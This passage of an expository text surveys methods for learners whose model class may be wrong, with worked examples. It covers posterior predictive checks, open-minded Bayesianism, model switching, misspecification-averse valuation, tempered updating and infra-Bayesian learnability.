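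*When children are better learners than adults are* (Gopnik, 2017), a talk abstract, reports the same pattern among children in Peru and children in Oakland, California, who attended Head Start, an American preschool programme for low-income families. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one culture or income group. But older learners everywhere have both more experience and older brains, so finding the pattern in more places can't separate the two explanations.

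## Methods for a learner whose model class may be wrong

In the experiment with 100 projects, people who had learned little from the record came close to the right answer once a computer told them that their first answer was wrong. Bayes' rule provides no such warning, because it only compares the learner's models with one another. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have proposed several procedures to make up for this, but each has a drawback.

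### Checking the model against simulated data

A *posterior predictive check* tests a fitted model by asking whether it could plausibly have produced the data:

1. Fit the model by Bayes' rule.
2. Draw parameter values from the posterior and simulate a data set of the same size as the real one. Repeat this many times.
3. Choose a feature, such as the longest run of identical flips, and calculate it for the real data and for each simulated set.
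4. If the real value would be very unusual among the simulated ones, look for what the model leaves out and revise the class.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that good Bayesian practice is a cycle of fitting, checking and revising models, rather than waiting for a posterior to identify the true one.

Suppose a coin has alternated between heads and tails for twenty flips, and the analyst's only model is independent flips with an unknown bias and a uniform prior on that bias. The posterior is centred on 1/2. Twenty flips of a fair coin contain a run of three or more about 98% of the time, but the longest run in the data is one. Under the fitted model, the probability of this is about 1.4 in a million, so a thousand simulated sequences would almost certainly all contain a longer run. The analyst concludes that order matters and adds the "same or different" model.

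Checking the number of heads would have revealed nothing, because the posterior shifts the bias to match it. After twenty heads in twenty flips, the fitted model gives another twenty heads a probability of 21/41, or 0.51. So checks don't protect against faults that nobody thought to test for. But an analyst who tests enough features will find one that looks unusual by chance. No check would have helped the agent with the lamp, because its shape and colour models both fitted all its data.

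A common objection is that the revision follows no Bayesian rule. The new model had no prior weight, so conditioning cannot lead from the old posterior to the new one. Gelman and Shalizi accept this, and compare model checking to scientists rejecting a theory when its predictions fail. But the analyst still has to decide how much weight to give the new model. The "same or different" model gave the twenty flips a probability of 1/40. A model that predicts exactly these twenty flips, then heads forever, gives them a probability of 1. If the flips count in favour of any model they suggested, the analyst should prefer this absurd one unless its prior is much lower.

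### Adding a hypothesis later

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn call their proposed rules for this step *open-minded Bayesianism*. In *Bayesian learning*, De Heide (2021) presents joint work with Sterkenburg on whether an agent that follows these rules still converges to the truth.

The agent starts with some explicit hypotheses and a *catch-all*, which stands for every hypothesis nobody has formulated yet. Abner Shimony developed this idea. The catch-all makes no definite predictions, so including it leaves unknown quantities in every calculation. The "silent" version of the method avoids this by stating all probabilities on the assumption that one of the explicit hypotheses is true. In this version, when the agent adds a new hypothesis, it picks a current weight $p$ for it and multiplies the other weights by $1-p$. In the "hybrid" version, the agent takes the new hypothesis's prior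 weight from the catch-all's prior weight, then applies Bayes' rule to all the data so far.

Suppose the unknown-bias model starts with a weight of 0.9 and the catch-all with 0.1. After twenty alternating flips, someone proposes the "same or different" model, and the agent gives it 0.01 of the catch-all's weight. The result depends on whether the agent counts the first twenty flips as evidence for the new model.

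| Treatment of the first twenty flips | New model's weight after 20 flips | After 30 flips |
|---|---|---|
| They count in full | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| They don't count | 0.011 | 0.90 |

The problem of old evidence is how facts that people already knew can support a new theory, as they often seem to in science. Wenmackers and Romeijn's hybrid method allows such support. The objection is that this counts the data twice, since somebody formulated the hypothesis, and presumably chose its prior, in response to those same data.

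If the true hypothesis arrives and only finitely many others follow, every version converges, because from the last arrival on the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a grain of truth. But nobody can know when to stop proposing hypotheses. If new hypotheses keep arriving, the silent version can fail because nothing limits the weight they receive. Suppose the coin is fair, and each new hypothesis assigns probability 1 to heads on the next flip. If the agent gives each one a weight of 0.6 on arrival, its probability of heads will be at least 0.6 infinitely often.

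The hybrid version limits the total prior weight, but it can fail too. For example, say the true hypothesis, that the coin is fair, has a prior weight of 1/2, and the new hypotheses have prior weights of 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each new hypothesis is designed to give all the flips so far a probability of 1, give heads a probability of 0.9 on the next flip, and treat the coin as fair after that. The tenth has a prior weight of 1/2,048. If it arrives twenty flips after the ninth, every other hypothesis gave those twenty flips a probability below one in 500,000. The tenth therefore starts with odds of more than 280 to 1 in its favor, and the agent predicts heads with a probability of about 0.9. This can happen repeatedly after slightly longer waits, even though the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/2 throughout.

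Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a mixture fixed before the data arrive. Here the mixture changes in response to the data, and the new hypotheses are scored as if they had predicted flips that were seen before they were added.

Sterkenburg and de Heide remove that credit in their forward-looking version by setting a new hypothesis's probability for the old data equal to the probability that the agent itself gave those data. The hypothesis then enters with its prior weight, as in the second row of the table, and the tenth overfitted hypothesis would enter at about 0.0005. They prove that if all new weights come from a limited reserve, the agent's next-step predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. The regret bound also carries over, so after a hypothesis enters with a prior weight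 of 0.01, the agent's further loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 6.6 bits.

In exchange, the agent ignores any real support that the old data provided. In the example, it needs about ten extra flips as a result, but the loss could matter a great deal when new data are scarce. The method also doesn't determine when to look for a new hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that a formal model check could determine this, but they leave open how such a check would affect convergence.

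### Switching to a rival model

An agent can also use one model at a time and replace it when another does clearly better. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent with two models, each with its own unknown parameters. The agent chooses actions using the current model and updates the parameters of both by Bayes' rule. It also tracks the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of all the data under the rival model divided by their probability under the current one. The agent switches models when this ratio exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ greater than 1, and it can switch back by the same rule. Ba rules out averaging the two models because people can hardly assign probabilities to conflicting world views, such as Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy.

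In Ba's main example, an artist's average revenue is $(\text{effort} + \text{talent}) \times \text{demand}$. Effort can be 0, 1 or 2 and costs 0, 1.5 or 5. True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so an effort of 1 is best. The artist is wrong about talent and has to infer demand from sales.

| Believed talent | Effort | Average revenue | Inferred demand | Effort that then looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
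| 2 (overconfident) | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 (overconfident) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Like the worker who overestimated ability, the overconfident artist lowers effort until it reaches 0, where the false model predicts average sales exactly. The underconfident artist keeps switching between effort levels 1 and 2, and no single level of demand fits the sales at both. The evidence for a rival model with the right talent therefore grows without limit, and the artist eventually abandons the false model, however high the threshold is.

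The prior also affects whether the overconfident artist ever switches. Suppose the prior puts a weight of 0.1 on a demand of 1. While effort stays at 0, the version of the model with that demand assigns the sales their true probabilities, so the model as a whole assigns them at least a tenth of their true probability. The Bayes factor in favour of the truth therefore can't exceed 10, and an artist with a threshold of 20 never switches. Ba proves more generally that a model can persist against every alternative model, including the true one, if it has a suitably stable self-confirming equilibrium and its prior puts a weight of more than $1/\alpha$ on the equilibrium's parameters.

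Lowering the threshold makes it easier for the agent to abandon a false model, but also easier to abandon a true one after a run of misleading data. If the agent switches to a false model and its actions then produce data that fit that model, it may never return to the true one. A false model with few parameters can be harder to abandon than a correct one with many, because the correct one spreads its prior probability over more parameter values.

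*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, also considers agents who compare their model with many rivals. If the number of rivals is unlimited, the agent may abandon even the true model, because some rival can always overfit the data. If the number is limited and the threshold is high enough relative to it, the earlier results hold. In the paper's application to investors, extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and never see evidence against their view, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn the true conditions. As with the closed door, comparing models can't correct a belief about an action that the agent never takes.

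### Caution that grows with the misfit

An agent that has no better model can still act more carefully when its models fit badly. Take the agent that believes a coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 when it is really 0.6. Before each flip, somebody offers it a bet that pays 1 on heads and costs 2 on tails. Once the agent is certain of 0.8, it expects to gain 0.4 per bet, so it always accepts. It loses 0.2 per bet on average, when it could have refused and lost nothing.

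Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes an agent that updates its weights by Bayes' rule but values actions more cautiously. For each model $Q$, the agent considers other distributions $P$ that would make the action turn out worse, with a penalty for their distance from $Q$. It values an action $a$ with payoff $u$ at

$$\sum_Q w(Q)\,\min_P\left(\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\right).$$

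The number $\lambda$, which is unrelated to Carnap's λ, measures the agent's concern about misspecification. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the penalty is so large that only the model itself matters, and the agent maximises expected payoff as usual. When $\lambda$ is very large, the agent considers almost only the worst case. An agent certain that the probability of heads is 0.8 should refuse the bet on heads if $\lambda$ is above about 0.45.

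Lanzani makes $\lambda$ depend on the data. The agent divides the probability of the observations under the best of a much wider set of distributions by their probability under its own best model. $\lambda$ is the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of observations and by a constant $c$. If the truth is in the model class, $\lambda$ goes to zero. For the misspecified coin agent, it approaches the best model's KL divergence divided by $c$, or $0.105/c$. With $c = 0.1$, the agent values the bet at about −0.61 and refuses it. With $c = 0.5$, it values the bet at 0.23, so it keeps betting and losing.

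For any given decision problem, Lanzani proves that a suitable $c$ gives the agent two guarantees, each up to an error as small as we like:

- Its long-run average payoff is at least what it could have secured against the worst possible outcomes.
- If its class contains a close enough approximation to the truth, it does no worse than a correctly specified agent might do when it gets stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium.

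If the agent's concern grows much faster or much more slowly with the misfit, one of these guarantees fails in some problems. When concern grows too slowly and the agent settles on one action, that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. When concern grows too quickly, the agent ends up preparing for the worst case among all distributions that its models don't rule out.

The agent may also never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models explain the results of a cautious policy well. As the bank follows that policy, its concern that its models are wrong falls, so it tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain those results badly, so its concern rises and it returns to the cautious policy.

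Lanzani also applies the theory to people who treat their average tax rate as if it applied to each extra unit of income. Where rates rise with income, such people underestimate the tax on extra work and work too much. Concern about misspecification reduces this overwork, because working more exposes them to more of the tax uncertainty that they can't explain. Lanzani cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40% of people had beliefs that fitted this simplification but 20% fewer acted on it. This is consistent with his theory but doesn't establish that worry about a wrong model caused the difference. Concern can also make a mistake worse, as it does in Lanzani's example of a buyer who neglects a correlation.

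### Taking smaller steps than Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule drives the coin agent away from the weights of 1/3 and 2/3 that would have predicted the flips correctly. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior after each observation:

$$w_{n+1} = (1-\gamma_{n+1})\,w_n + \gamma_{n+1}\,w_{\text{Bayes}}.$$

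Here $w_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the result of applying Bayes' rule to the current weights, and the fraction $\gamma_n$ shrinks as data accumulate, for example as $1/n$. Psychologists introduced rules of this form in the 1960s to describe how people react to evidence. Bervoets and colleagues prove that if the class is finite and the observations are independent, the agent's predictions converge with probability one to the mixture of its models closest to the truth.

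To see why, suppose the coin agent has reached a weight of 2/3 on 0.8. Under Bayes' rule, a head would raise the weight to 8/9 and a tail would lower it to 1/3. Heads come up 60% of the time, so the average is $0.6 \times \frac{8}{9} + 0.4 \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$, and the weight doesn't change on average. The average change is downwards above 2/3 and upwards below it. When the steps are small, the random fluctuations average out and the weight settles at 2/3. But under the full rule, the log odds drift towards certainty in 0.8. Tempering, by raising every likelihood to the power 1/2, would only halve the speed of this drift.

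A Bayesian could get equally good predictions in the long run by adding all the mixtures to the class, but the new rule needs weights only on the original models. The rule also provides a test of the class, which must be wrong if all the models make different predictions and the weights don't approach certainty in one of them. With a fixed fraction $\gamma$, the predictions keep moving around the best mixture, and they stay closer to it when $\gamma$ is smaller.

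The rule can do worse than Bayes' rule when the agent wants to know which hypothesis is true rather than predict what will happen next. In an example from Bervoets and colleagues, a signal appears with probability 2/3 in the true state and 1/3 in the other, but the agent thinks these probabilities are 9/10 and 1/10. A Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, while the cautious learner's probability for it settles at 17/24. If the agent instead has the signal backwards and thinks the probabilities are 1/10 and 9/10, the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the cautious learner still gives the true state probability 7/24. The rule alone gives no way to tell which case applies.

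### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

All these agents' hypotheses assign a probability to every observation. In Vanessa Kosoy's framework, *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave part of the environment unspecified. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered flip is heads" contains every distribution in which those flips are heads, with any probabilities for the odd-numbered ones. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case over the set.

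A bet on two yes-or-no questions shows how such an agent behaves. For each question, yes and no are equally likely, and the two questions' answers are independent. A predictor knows both answers and can foresee how the agent would respond to each question. The predictor chooses one question, which the agent can answer or decline. A right answer wins 1.10 and a wrong one loses 1.

A Bayesian who assumes that the predictor's choice has nothing to do with the answers expects $0.5 \times 1.10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$ and accepts. But the predictor picks a question that the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so the true expectation is

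$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475.$$

The infra-Bayesian agent's hypothesis includes every way the predictor's choice could depend on the answers. The agent's worst case is therefore −0.475 if it bets and 0 if it declines, so it declines.

A Bayesian with a better model class could also avoid most of the loss if the bet is repeated. Suppose it gives a prior weight of 0.01 to the model "I win only a quarter of these bets". Every loss then multiplies the odds of that model by 1.5 and every win halves them, so the agent would typically stop betting after about 18 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent loses nothing during those rounds. It also doesn't need a model of how the predictor works, which is useful because an agent generally can't have a complete model of a world that contains a predictor of its own behaviour. But its caution would make it turn down a bet worth 0.05 if somebody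 chose the question by tossing a coin.

To learn, the agent needs several hypotheses of this kind, called *laws*. For each law, we imagine an adversary who knows the agent's policy and does as much harm as the law permits. The agent's regret under the law is its expected loss against this adversary minus the smallest expected loss any policy could achieve against it. A set of laws is *learnable* if some family of policies makes the regret under every law go to zero as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

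The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains two learnability results. First, any set of laws is learnable if each law only restricts what can happen after each action on the current turn. The agent can learn by mostly repeating the action with the lowest average loss so far and trying the others less and less often. Second, Kosoy proved the same for laws with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can always get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does. These theorems don't cover irreversible mistakes, such as going through the one-way door.

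The essay calls the guarantees "pretty weak", because a policy can have low regret under every law in the set and still behave foolishly. Here is a version of its argument with simple numbers. On each turn the world is either kind, and the agent loses nothing, or unkind, and the agent loses 3. Touching a hot stove always adds a loss of 1. Suppose a policy touches the stove as long as kind and unkind turns alternate exactly, and never touches it after the pattern breaks. Suppose also that each law only limits the probability of an unkind turn. If a law lets the adversary make every turn unkind, the agent loses 3 per turn when the adversary does so, but only 2.5 on average when turns alternate, even with the burns. If a law doesn't allow this, a long alternation is very improbable. So the policy has low regret under every law, but in a world that does alternate, the agent burns itself forever.

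Adding the law "every second turn is kind" rules this policy out. An agent that avoids the stove would then lose at most 1.5 per turn, while one that follows the policy could lose 2.5. A law can help without describing the whole pattern. Suppose the unkind turns are those whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1, which is about 61% of turns. No model with finitely many states produces this sequence, so an ordinary learner limited to such models could have a policy that fails on it. But a simple law can require every fourth and every ninth turn to be kind, so that the adversary can make at most two thirds of turns unkind. An agent that avoids the stove then loses at most 2 per turn, while one that touches it throughout the real sequence loses about 2.8, so no policy with low regret under this law can do that.

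The remaining difficulty is finding a manageable set of laws that covers the environments an agent is likely to meet. One idea is to add laws that limit how bad everything else can be, such as "at least ten of every hundred turns are kind". But a world would break every law of this form if its blocks of kind and unkind turns kept getting longer, like the doubling blocks of heads and tails. A limit on the agent's average lifetime loss would have to depend on how far-sighted the agent is, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow.
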